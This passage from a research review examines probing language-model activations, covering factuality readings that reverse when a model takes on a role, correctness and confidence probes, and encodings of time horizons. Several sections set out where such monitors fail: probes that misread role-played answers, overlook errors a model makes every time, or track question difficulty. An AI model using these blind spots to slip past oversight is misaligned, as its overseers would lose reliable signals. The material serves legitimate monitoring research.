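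Labels collected before a model is updated aren't always valid afterward. Danger labels are still valid, because an overdose is as dangerous after the update as before. But an update changes which questions the model gets right, so a probe for the model's own chance of success needs labels made by grading the updated model's answers.

### Factuality readings that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied how representations change while the weights stay fixed. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions, added each answer in turn, and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a logistic regression on these activations to separate factual from non-factual answers.

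In a warm-up test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with inverted answers. The probe's readings reversed, scoring false answers as more factual than true ones. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99 to 12 percent. The probe might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers retrained it on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day examples, where it had to find a direction that separates true from false in both.

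They then replayed two conversations from other models. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. They subtracted the probe's factuality score for the false answer from its score for the true one and added up the differences over all questions. This margin stayed roughly stable for basic science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, which means the probe now gave the false answers higher scores overall.

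The model's answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Accuracy without a conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The readings changed in much the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying another model's words. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in the 4-billion version. Steering was also unreliable. Pushing activations along a direction that normally made the model answer "Yes" had the opposite effect after the chakras conversation, though not after the one about consciousness.

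### A change of encoding or a change of role

The science questions did not reverse, as they would have if the model had started to encode truth in the opposite direction. The direction therefore kept its meaning for most facts, while the answers on one topic moved along it. One explanation is that the direction tracks what the character the model is playing would believe, which in ordinary conversation nearly always agrees with the facts.

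Two further experiments support this explanation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings switched with the side the model was playing. When the model instead wrote a science-fiction story on request, the readings changed far less, even if the story was about a language model that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation over a lasting change in what the model knows or believes.

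They didn't establish the mechanism, and they tested only a few conversations. The chakras result is clearer than the consciousness one, because the right answers about consciousness are open to dispute. The model may still separate true from false on these topics along another direction. A researcher could look for one by training a new probe within the conversation, on general and topical questions together, and testing it on new topical questions. If the new probe succeeded, refitting could recover the truth, but refitting won't help if the activations reflect only the role.

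A developer can copy a conversation at any point, add questions with known answers and check the probe's readings on them, as Lampinen and colleagues did. But general science questions would not have exposed the reversal in either conversation. Only questions about the disputed topic do, and someone would have to write and label them for each new conversation. The result might also soon be out of date, since the readings in the scripted argument reversed from one message to the next.

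## Confidence: reading how likely the model is to be right

Lampinen and colleagues' factuality probes scored answers that the researchers supplied, but a confidence reading estimates how likely the model's own answer is to be right, for example when it tells the Tylenol user that 8,000 milligrams is an overdose. Neuroscientists have looked for the same quantity in animals. Because an animal can't state a percentage, the researchers measure what it will stake on its choice.

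### Confidence in the brain

In 2008 Adam Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to judge which of two odours was stronger in a mixture. After a rat chose, but before it learned whether it would be rewarded, many neurons in its orbitofrontal cortex fired at rates that matched how likely the choice was to be right. When the researchers delayed the reward, rats waited longer for it after choices for which a model of the task predicted high confidence. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* reports that waiting time reflects a rat's confidence much better than reaction time does.

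In a 2009 study, Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen let monkeys decline the bet instead. A monkey watched a cloud of moving dots and looked at one of two targets to report their direction. On some trials, a third target offered a smaller but certain reward. *Metacognition in human decision-making* explains that the researchers recorded from the lateral intraparietal cortex, where a neuron's firing builds up as evidence accumulates for the target it responds to most. *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders* notes that firing was in the intermediate range when the monkey took the certain reward. The same activity therefore predicted both the monkey's choice of direction and whether it would bet on that choice.

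Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, built a close counterpart of a correctness probe. They fitted a logistic decoder to predict whether a monkey's choice was right from spike counts in this area, taken in a 100-millisecond window just before the monkey reported the choice. Its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.57 for a decoder that used only eye position. This was surprising because the neurons' average firing rate reaches the same level before every choice of their preferred target, however hard the trial. But some neurons fire more when the motion is strong and others when the decision has taken a long time, and these differences cancel in the average. The monkeys could not report confidence in this task, so the result shows only that the information was available. The decoder's output resembled people's confidence reports in a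 similar task, for example by falling as decisions took longer.

Uncertainty about a stimulus is related to confidence but distinct from it. If a grating's tilt is 40 degrees give or take 10, an animal can be unsure of the tilt and still be certain that the grating leans to the right. In many theories, a population of neurons encodes a probability distribution over the stimulus, and the distribution's width represents the uncertainty (Machado De Azevedo Neto, 2020, *Probabilistic Representation in Human Visual Cortex Reflects Uncertainty in Serial Decisions*). Edgar Walker and colleagues (2020) decoded such a distribution from monkeys' visual cortex on every trial. The width varied between trials, and taking it into account improved their predictions of the monkeys' choices. In *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020)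 found a signal of uncertainty that a decoder using only average responses would miss, in how much neurons' responsiveness varies.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Does confidence come from the same signal as the decision, or from a separate evaluation of it? Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, put the alternatives in one mathematical framework. Dots move left ($d=-1$) or right ($d=1$). A person receives a noisy sample $X_{\text{act}}$, whose average is $d$, and answers "right" if it is above zero. Confidence is the probability that the answer $a$ matches the true direction, given a second internal quantity, $X_{\text{conf}}$:

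$$z = P(a=d \mid X_{\text{conf}}, a)$$

In a first-order model, $X_{\text{conf}}$ and $X_{\text{act}}$ are the same. If both directions are equally common and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, confidence is

$$z = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|X_{\text{act}}|/\sigma^2}}$$

With σ = 1, a sample of 0.05 gives a confidence of 52 percent and a sample of 1 gives 88 percent. Confidence can't fall below 50 percent, because any sample that favoured the other direction would have led to the other answer. Yet people often notice a mistake as soon as they make it.

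A second-order model can explain this. Here $X_{\text{conf}}$ is a separate sample that correlates with $X_{\text{act}}$ to some degree, and the person uses it to judge the decision much as they would judge someone else's. Suppose the two samples have independent noise with σ = 1, the person has answered "right", and $X_{\text{conf}}$ is −1. On its own, that sample gives a 12 percent chance that the dots moved right. But the answer is evidence too, since a person with this much noise is right 84 percent of the time. Combining the two gives

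$$z = \frac{0.12\times0.84}{0.12\times0.84+0.88\times0.16} \approx 0.42$$

so the person thinks the answer was probably wrong. Fleming and Daw also describe a post-decisional model, in which $X_{\text{conf}}$ is the original sample plus evidence that arrives after the choice. It also lets confidence drop below 50 percent.

Under a first-order account, a language model's stated confidence would be a readout of the probabilities that produced its answer, while a second-order account would require a further evaluation of the answer.

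### Three numbers for one answer

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, had to name the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. The model answered York instead of Glasgow and gave its confidence as 85 out of 100. A probe on its activations put the chance that the answer was right at 0.665.

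The 85 is verbal confidence, a self-report like the number a model might give for its mood. The 0.665 is a probe's estimate of correctness. A third measure, token probability, is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer as it wrote them. It depends on the wording. If a model gives 45 percent to "FBI" and 45 percent to "Federal Bureau of Investigation", each wording gets only 45 percent, although the model gives 90 percent to the answer they share. Token probability can also be misleadingly high, because a model whose reasoning has already settled on York is almost sure to write "York" at the end. This may be why average token probability predicted correctness poorly for Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers. On trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.83 for verbal confidence.

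Verbal confidence is also imperfect in leading commercial models. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured its AUROC on seven sets of AI safety tasks as 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini.

Much of this research goes back to 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. Other researchers then trained probes on activations to tell true statements from false ones, and later to predict whether a model's own answer would be right. Lugoloobi and colleagues could predict this to some extent before the model had written anything.

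Reading confidence after the model answers usually works better than reading it before. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2027) compared the two on factual, logical and mathematical questions. Verbal confidence was usually better calibrated and more predictive after the answer, both in five open models and in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the open models, linear probes did better than verbal confidence both before and after the answer. They lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.17 to 0.20 on factual and logical questions, but on mathematics by only 0.01 before the answer and 0.06 after it.

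### How Gemma 3 27B produces its stated confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced where verbal confidence comes from in Gemma 3 27B. The model answered trivia questions and got 77 percent right. The researchers then put each question and answer into a new prompt, followed by a line break and instructions to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model then gave its rating.

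The model might compute its confidence only at that final colon, using the question and answer. Or it might compute its confidence while processing the answer and retrieve it at the colon. The activation at the line break after the answer can distinguish these possibilities, because it comes before the request for a rating and can't be affected by it. If that activation already contains the confidence that the model later outputs, the model must have computed it before the request.

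Kumaran and colleagues first steered the model by finding directions associated with high and low confidence and adding them to the activation at one position and layer at a time. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon also worked, but in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the last token before the answer, whose activation determines the answer's first token.

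They then used activation patching on answers that the model had rated highly. Replacing the answer's tokens with an average over other trials hid the answer from the model, and its ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the line break in a single layer raised the ratings part of the way back. In a related test that left the answers visible, replacing the line break's activation with an average over 100 trials partly disrupted the ratings.

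The activation at the line break might still encode the content of the answer rather than a judgement about it. To rule this out, the researchers swapped activations between questions. When a highly rated answer received the line-break activation of a poorly rated one, its rating fell, although the prompt stayed the same. The reverse swap raised the rating. Both changes were larger than the disruption caused by swaps between answers with similar ratings.

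Attention blocking showed how the information moves. In a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, Kumaran and colleagues cut the attention from one position to another across 12 neighbouring layers:

| Blocked attention | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Line break to answer | about 20% | 22–28 |
| Final colon to line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Final colon to question and answer | about 10% | – |
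| Final colon to a control token | about 10% | – |

Confidence therefore passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. The model doesn't seem to recompute it at the colon from the question and answer, since blocking that route had no more effect than the control. But each block left about four in five ratings unchanged, so other routes must carry some of the information. In the longer prompt, blocking the path from colon to line break had no effect. The researchers suspect that the information passed through the 100-plus tokens of instructions between the two.

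The activation at the line break also contains information beyond the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities accounted for 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence, and the line-break activation accounted for a further 38 percent. But stated confidence was worse than average token probability at predicting which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

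Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence is second-order. Their results would also fit a post-decisional account, in which the model keeps processing the same evidence after it has written the answer. The prompt also opens by telling the model that it will see an answer it gave earlier, which could itself cause the model to evaluate that answer. The main pattern held on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral, however, disrupting the line break alone had little effect, because the written reasoning contained copies of the information.

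### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The forecasting model of Sarfati and colleagues ranked its answers as well as a probe did (AUROC of 0.758, against 0.756 for the probe), but it was overconfident at the top of the scale. When it stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right only 70 percent of the time. Below 0.5, its stated confidence was nearly calibrated.

The probe stayed better calibrated than stated confidence on new kinds of questions, although its error grew. Its ECE was 0.044 on questions like those used in training, 0.064 on sports questions and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage. The figures for stated confidence were 0.093, 0.089 and 0.178. The gap was larger in two general-purpose GLM models, which had no special training in forecasting. A probe lowered the ECE from 0.287 to 0.054 in one and from 0.255 to 0.102 in the other.

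This comparison favours the probe, whose training fits its output to actual outcomes. A fairer rival is stated confidence after someone has rescaled it using outcomes. Xi and colleagues made that comparison with Qwen3-14B. They trained a probe on trivia questions and tested it on three other sets of factual questions:

| Questions | Answers right | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
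| TriviaQA (same set as training) | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Rescaling the stated confidence on trivia questions lowered its ECE on those questions to 0.013, about the same as the probe's. On the other three sets, the rescaled confidence had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe. The probe's main advantage is therefore that its calibration carries over to other factual questions.

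On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the probe trained on trivia still ranked right answers above wrong ones, but its probabilities were off. This could happen if the model is right more or less often on the new problems than on the training questions. Suppose half the training answers are right but 90 percent of the new ones are, and right and wrong answers otherwise look the same as before. The odds of being right are then nine times higher for every answer. The ranking stays the same, but an answer that the probe scores at 50 percent should get 90 percent, and one that it scores at 20 percent should get 69.

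Probes do better on mathematics when they are trained on it. Sarfati and colleagues trained one on Qwen3-8B and tested it on harder competition problems, where it reached an AUROC of 0.894 and an ECE of 0.083. For a version of the model that had already learned to state calibrated confidence, the probe ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.929, though its ECE of 0.143 was slightly worse than the 0.125 achieved by rescaling the model's stated confidence.

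### How much of the signal is difficulty

The forecasting probe already had an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. It could have achieved this by detecting only whether the news articles in the prompt mentioned the answer, without detecting anything about the model's own judgement. The model was right 86 to 94 percent of the time when the articles mentioned the answer, compared with 26 to 33 percent when they didn't, so this information alone would be enough to rank forecasts quite well.

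*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this kind of explanation with logic puzzles, using Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. A probe read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from attempts that had not yet stated an answer. It predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probability.

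Kirin then generated 1,164 new puzzles and gave the rival predictor six facts about each one, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. Using these facts and token probability, the rival predictor scored 0.681, while the probe scored 0.683. Adding the probe to the rival predictor raised its score to 0.734, but this gain of 0.053 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The comparison somewhat favored the rival predictor because one of the six facts was which option is correct, which nobody would know for a new puzzle. Even so, features of the question predict much of what the probe predicts.

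To control for difficulty, Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle. The probe scored the right one higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs, so it does detect something besides difficulty. It may be detecting how early an attempt states its answer, since the wrong attempt did so sooner in most pairs and the probe's success was concentrated in those pairs. A simple classifier that used only the words of the same 48 tokens did about as well, at 75 percent. On grade-school mathematics, the probe scored the right answer higher in 53 percent of pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

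Xi and colleagues found a similar weakness in their probes. The probes mainly detect which questions the model can answer. Among answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for Ministral-3-8B, well below the figures for all questions together. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score was hardly better than choosing the most common answer.

The probe also misses errors that the model makes every time. Xi and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer in every order, the probe still estimated, on average, a 0.67 chance that the answer was right. An overdose warning based on a firmly learned misconception would probably get a high score too.

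### Finding the step that went wrong

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested probes on hard mathematics problems with two Qwen3 models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters. A probe that predicted whether a solution was correct had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked or retracted its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The gap was smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had required in advance to conclude that the activations added information beyond those features.

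They located the fatal step by restarting the model from many points in each wrong solution and counting how often it still reached the right answer. If a valid approach fails because of a sign error, the success rate is high before the error and close to zero afterwards. The fatal step is the first one after which the rate never exceeds 10 percent.

The correctness probe missed most wrong solutions that contained a fatal step. In the larger model, it gave 81 percent of them at least an even chance of being right, compared with 47 percent of wrong solutions that the model could still have rescued at every point. A probe can miss this many errors and still be calibrated overall if most solutions are right. A probe with different training labels and settings tended to score solutions with a fatal step lower than the rescuable ones, so the activations alone don't determine which group has the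 higher miss rate.

Probes also could not reliably find the fatal step. Fatal steps tend to come late, so the researchers compared each probe with a rule that guesses a late step from the solution's length alone. In the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes beat it in one of two versions. In the larger model, the only probe tested did worse than the rule in each of five runs. This may be partly because which step is fatal depends on the rest of the solution, which the activations up to that step may not determine.

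Likely errors can also be hard to fix even after a probe detects them. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) used a correctness probe to decide when a model should pause and ask a second model, usually a copy of itself, a question. The probe's predictions were reasonably calibrated, but the interruptions ruined correct solutions as often as they fixed wrong ones. It is easier to use a probe to decide when a model should decline to answer. Accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points when the model answered only the 70 percent of questions that Kirin's probe scored highest.

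### Training a model to state its probe's confidence

Many users see only a model's text, so they can't run a probe. In September 2026 Xi and colleagues described a way to put the probe's estimate into the text:

1. Sample 20 answers, with reasoning, to each of many trivia questions.
2. Let the probe score every answer.
3. Replace the confidence in the text with the probe's score, both in the reasoning and after the final answer. For York, 85 becomes 66.
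4. Discard samples whose wording no longer fits the number, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35.
5. Fine-tune the base version of the model on 10,000 of the remaining samples.

The new model needs no probe. For Qwen3-14B, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on trivia questions and from 0.542 to 0.113 on the other three sets. Its AUROC on those sets rose from 0.715 to 0.783. The same training without the replaced numbers left the ECE at 0.522, so the new numbers account for nearly all the improvement. A variant that gave every answer to a question the average probe score for that question lowered the ECE further, to 0.099. Averaging discards the differences between answers to the same question, which the probe measures poorly.

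Training on the share of the 20 sampled answers that were right, instead of the probe's score, gave an ECE of 0.227 on the other sets, even though that share is a better estimate of the model's accuracy on a question. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's score is easier to learn because it comes from the model's own activations. The sampled share also reflects variation that the activations don't encode, which the model can only memorise question by question.

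The new model also learns its teacher's mistakes. It remains confident in answers that it consistently gets wrong, and its stated confidence is no longer an independent check on the probe.

### An estimate fitted to outcomes

A correctness probe can accurately predict whether a model's answer is right without measuring the model's own confidence. Its training labels record whether answers were right, so the probe gives weight to anything in the activations that helps predict this. That can include the length of a proof, the presence of the answer in a news article or signs of haste, whether or not these affect the model's confidence. Similarly, an insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from age, mileage and type of car without measuring the driver's opinion of their own driving.

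An estimate of correctness can therefore differ from a reading of the model's own confidence even when both are accurate. If a model firmly believes something false about a drug, the estimate should be low and the confidence reading high. To read the model's confidence, a researcher needs different labels, such as the model's stated confidence or its willingness to bet on an answer, and has to test whether changing the activations changes the model's behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues ran such a test on the signal they found after the answer, and altering it changed the confidence rating. That signal is more likely to reflect the model's own confidence than a probe fitted to outcomes, even if the probe predicts correctness better.

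## Time: horizons, elapsed events and progress through a task

An animal that has to act at the right moment needs a record of how long it has waited. *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* illustrates several ways neurons could keep this record. Their firing rates could rise steadily until the animal acts, or each neuron could fire at its own moment, so that the population's activity traces a curve. Their activity could also vary less regularly, as long as the population's state is different at each moment, because a decoder can't tell apart two moments with the same state.

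### How monkeys time an interval

Neuroscientists looked for these codes in two monkeys that had learned to wait either 800 or 1,500 milliseconds after a flash before pressing a button or moving their eyes. They recorded from the medial frontal cortex. The monkeys needed this area for the task, because their timing got worse when a drug silenced it. Only 47 of 416 neurons had firing rates that rose in a straight line, as a simple stopwatch would require. Most had complicated firing patterns that stretched when the monkey waited longer and shrank when it waited less.

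In part of the activity space, the population's activity followed the same path during short and long waits, but at different speeds. The first two principal components, which accounted for nearly 40 percent of the variance, stretched almost perfectly with the wait, while the third hardly stretched. The researchers grouped the waits by length and used the shortest and longest to find the dimensions that stretched best. The speed of the activity in those dimensions predicted the average wait in the other groups with an R squared of 0.87. Because this figure is based on group averages, it doesn't show how precisely a decoder could read a single wait.

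Because of this stretching, position on the curve in these dimensions gives the fraction of the wait that has passed. Activity 750 milliseconds into a 1,500-millisecond wait resembles activity 400 milliseconds into an 800-millisecond wait, since both are halfway. A decoder trained on the short waits would therefore read 750 milliseconds as about 400. To work out the elapsed time, a decoder also needs the speed along the curve.

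In another common task, Ready-Set-Go, the animal measures an interval between two flashes and then reproduces it. According to *A cerebellar mechanism for learning prior distributions of time intervals*, both people and monkeys produce intervals that are too close to the average of those they have experienced, especially when the interval is long. A Bayesian estimator would do the same, because the average is a useful guide when the measurement is noisy. Perkins and colleagues describe a recording in which a monkey did this task in blocks, some with intervals of 480 to 800 milliseconds and others with intervals of 800 to 1,200. An 800-millisecond interval appears in both kinds of block, and the bias should make the monkey's reproduction of it too short in the first kind and too long in the second.

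Sohn (2019), in *Bayesian Computation through Cortical Latent Dynamics*, found that such expectations warp activity in the frontal cortex. In artificial recurrent networks that performed the task, a curved manifold made this warping possible. A linear readout of a curve pulls extreme values toward the middle, as with the danger scores on a half circle. Suppose intervals from 480 to 800 milliseconds lie along an arc that turns through 120 degrees, with 640 in the middle, and a readout measures position along the straight line between the ends. If the readout is accurate near the middle, its estimate is

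$$\hat t = 640 + 153\,\sin\varphi$$

where φ runs from −60 to 60 degrees. An interval of 720 milliseconds then reads 716, but 800 reads 772 and 480 reads 508. For the danger scores this pull was an error, but here it improves the estimates, because extreme measurements are often partly due to noise.

Dotov, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifolds in the Medial Premotor Cortex During Switching From Attending to Tapping*, recorded neural activity in two monkeys that watched a flashing metronome for at least three intervals before tapping along with it. The activity began to loop in time with the flashes before the monkeys moved, and the loops grew with each flash. When tapping began, the activity moved to a different region. A classifier using six dimensions for one monkey and three for the other distinguished watching from tapping with 89 and 92 percent accuracy. The classifier identified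 the stage of the task, not how much time had passed. The researchers had also resampled every interval to the same number of points before decoding, which removes differences in duration.

### Four kinds of time in a language model

A language model has no built-in clock. It receives the same tokens whether a user takes a minute or a day to answer, unless the text gives the time. A conversation can still involve several quantities related to time, and each might be useful to monitor for a different reason.

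| Quantity | Example from the Tylenol conversation | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | The date the model assumes it is today | Noticing that its medical advice may be out of date |
| Time horizon | Relief tonight, or liver damage over the coming days | Checking which consequences its plan takes into account |
| Time since an event | Hours since the user took the tablets, or messages since they mentioned it | Checking that the model hasn't lost track of the overdose |
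| Progress | The share of its reasoning that is complete | Knowing how long there is to intervene before it replies |

Most evidence on dates concerns years that appear in the text, such as the logarithmic curve of years in GPT-2. *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026) describes a similar result by Lingyu Li and colleagues, who had models rate the similarity of pairs of years. The ratings compressed distances logarithmically around a reference year, and probes suggested that early layers encode years as numbers and later layers encode their distance from that reference. But a model can represent 1995 accurately without representing today's date. To read a model's estimate of today's date, a researcher would have to keep the question the same and vary the hints about when it is being asked.

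### The horizon of a plan

Gupta and Shenk studied the horizon and concluded that language models encode it logarithmically, in line with the Weber-Fechner law of human perception. Weber's part of the law is that the smallest difference people can notice is a fixed share of the quantity. If someone can just tell 100 grams from 105, they need a difference of about 10 grams at 200. Fechner assumed that every just-noticeable difference adds the same amount to the sensation *S*. For a stimulus of intensity *I*, this gives

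$$dS = c\,\frac{dI}{I}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = c\,\ln I + \text{constant}$$

On such a scale, the step from one day to ten is as large as the step from ten days to 100.

The monkeys' waits fit Weber's part of the law, since long waits varied more than short ones. A logarithmic code with constant noise would produce this pattern, because a fixed error on a log scale is a fixed percentage of the interval. A linear code whose noise grows in proportion to the interval would also produce it, so evidence for a logarithmic code has to come from the neural activity.

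Gupta and Shenk looked for it in seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters:

1. They trained a linear probe at each layer to separate short horizons from long ones. In one set of sentences, only a phrase differed, such as "this afternoon" or "in five years". In another, the activity implied the horizon, such as paying a utility bill or drawing up an estate plan.
2. They wrote sentences about an awaited event in ten versions, from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years", that differed only in the time phrase.
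3. They averaged the activations at the last token for each of the ten phrases and projected the averages onto the probe's direction.
4. They fitted the results to the logarithm of the number of days.

The fit had a mean R squared across layers of 0.905 to 0.954, depending on the model, so the direction learned from yes-or-no labels also puts intermediate horizons roughly in order. But each average covers about 500 sentences, which removes most of the variation between scenarios, so a monitor applied to a single sentence would do worse. Some of the test phrases also appeared in the training sentences, where "next year", "in five years", "in a decade" and "in fifty years" all marked a long horizon.

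The high R squared is weak evidence for a logarithmic scale because the logarithms of the ten levels rise almost linearly with their rank. The levels run from 1 day through 7, 30, 182 and 365 days up to 500 years, and each is typically two to seven times the one before. The squared correlation between their logarithms and the ranks from 1 to 10 is 0.99, so a model that encoded only the order of the phrases, in equal steps, would produce nearly the same fit.

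Gupta and Shenk compared the two explanations using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a formula fits, with a penalty for each parameter. They treated AIC differences of up to 6 as inconclusive. They also tested a formula with two straight segments on the log scale, which allows the slope to change.

| Model | R squared of log fit | AIC advantage of log over rank | AIC advantage of two segments over log |
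|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.923 | 3.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.944 | 2.8 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.936 | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.954 | 2.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 4.8 | 19.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.921 | 3.4 | 19.4 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.905 | 3.0 | 19.6 |

The logarithm fit better than rank in all seven models, but always by less than the researchers' own cutoff. With ten points, an advantage of 3 means that the rank formula leaves about 35 percent more variance unexplained, which would lower an R squared of 0.95 only to about 0.93. The logarithm also fit better in 97 percent of layers, but the layers of a model are not independent tests, and they were all tested on the same ten phrases.

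A formula with two segments fits much better than a single logarithm, and Gupta and Shenk attribute this to readings that level off at horizons of several centuries. They set the result aside because the formula includes the logarithm as a special case. The usual correction for small samples would also weaken the result, taking 11 points off the formula's advantage and leaving it above 6 in only three models. Less evenly spaced horizons would be a better test, for example one, two, three and four days followed by one, ten and 100 years. The gap between four days and a year should match the gap between three and four days if the model encodes rank, but be about 16 times as large if it encodes the logarithm.

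Gupta and Shenk's measurements don't support their description of the curve through the ten averages as close to straight in the middle layers. They divided the length of the curve by the straight-line distance between its ends, which gives 1 for a straight line and 1.57 for a half circle. In the middle third of the layers, the ratio was 3.3 to 4.8. The horizon can still increase steadily along the probe's direction while the curve winds in other directions. Some of the winding may come from the wording, since "in a decade" and "in fifty years" differ in more than the length of time.

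The sentences with implied horizons contain no time words, so they are a better test of whether probes detect more than such words. The best probes reached about 99 percent accuracy on these sentences too, but always at a deeper layer than on sentences with time phrases. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, accuracy peaked at layer 1 for time phrases and more than a third of the way through the network for implied horizons. This is consistent with the model having to work out the horizon from what it knows about the activity, but the probe could still be relying on associations between certain activities and long-term planning.

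Probes can be much more accurate than a model's own answers. Probes on Pythia-12B's activations distinguished short from long horizons with 99 percent accuracy, but when asked to label the same sentences, the model got only 63 percent right with time phrases and 70 percent without them.

Gupta and Shenk found a similar mismatch inside the models with patching experiments. They listed the ten attention heads whose outputs best revealed the horizon and the ten whose replacement most changed the model's output. With time phrases, the lists shared no heads in six models and one head in Qwen3-1.7B. Copying only the component along a horizon direction from a long-horizon run into a short-horizon run did change the output in six models. It had almost no effect in Llama-3.1-8B, which they think could be due to a fault in that run.

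### From horizon to choice

A model's time horizon matters most when it affects its choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. Safety motivated the work, since a short-sighted system poses different risks from one that can scheme over a long period.

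Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that time horizons from seconds to centuries form ordered clusters in the activations, but the direction encoding them changes across positions in the prompt. It stabilizes only over the four tokens that end the user's turn and begin the model's. At the start of this span, activations for short-term and long-term preferences overlap heavily. By its end they are clearly separate, and activations from prompts without a stated horizon have aligned with the others. The researchers interpret this as the point where attention turns a graded horizon into a choice between two options.

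This complicates the usual advice to read a quantity at the last token before the reply, because a probe there might mainly detect which option this model is about to choose. A probe at an earlier position could capture more about how long the time horizon is.

Probes read the preference most accurately at layer 26, where they separated short-term from long-term preferences 99.2 percent of the time. But steering worked best for changing it at layers 19 to 22, and much less well from layer 23 onward. At layer 22, steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4, and in open-ended answers it shifted the emphasis from urgent fixes to strategy. Slightly stronger steering made the writing worse.

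A plausible reason is that the attention part of layer 24 uses the preference. Four separate methods, including activation patching, identified it as important. A change made before layer 24 can affect that layer's output, but a change at layer 26 comes too late to do so, even though the preference is easy to read there.

The model did not use the horizon consistently. In 960 investment prompts, it chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum 47 to 53 percent of the time. Its choices depended on the order of the options rather than on the deadline. Several commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time on the same test.

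Without a deadline, language models were more patient than people. Researchers often describe human choices by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *r* after a delay of *D* days is worth

$$V = \frac{r}{1+kD}$$

Rios-Sialer and colleagues give a discount rate of *k* = 0.013 for people, which makes $100 in 100 days worth $43 today. The models' rates were below 0.005, and at 0.004 the same reward is worth $71. Asking the models to reason step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. A horizon reading from one kind of prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of the same model's choices under another.

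### Time since an event

Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of characters since the last line break is one example of time since an event. Conversations usually involve several such counts at once, such as the number of messages since the user mentioned the tablets and the number since the subject last changed. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) tested whether models keep two such counts separate.

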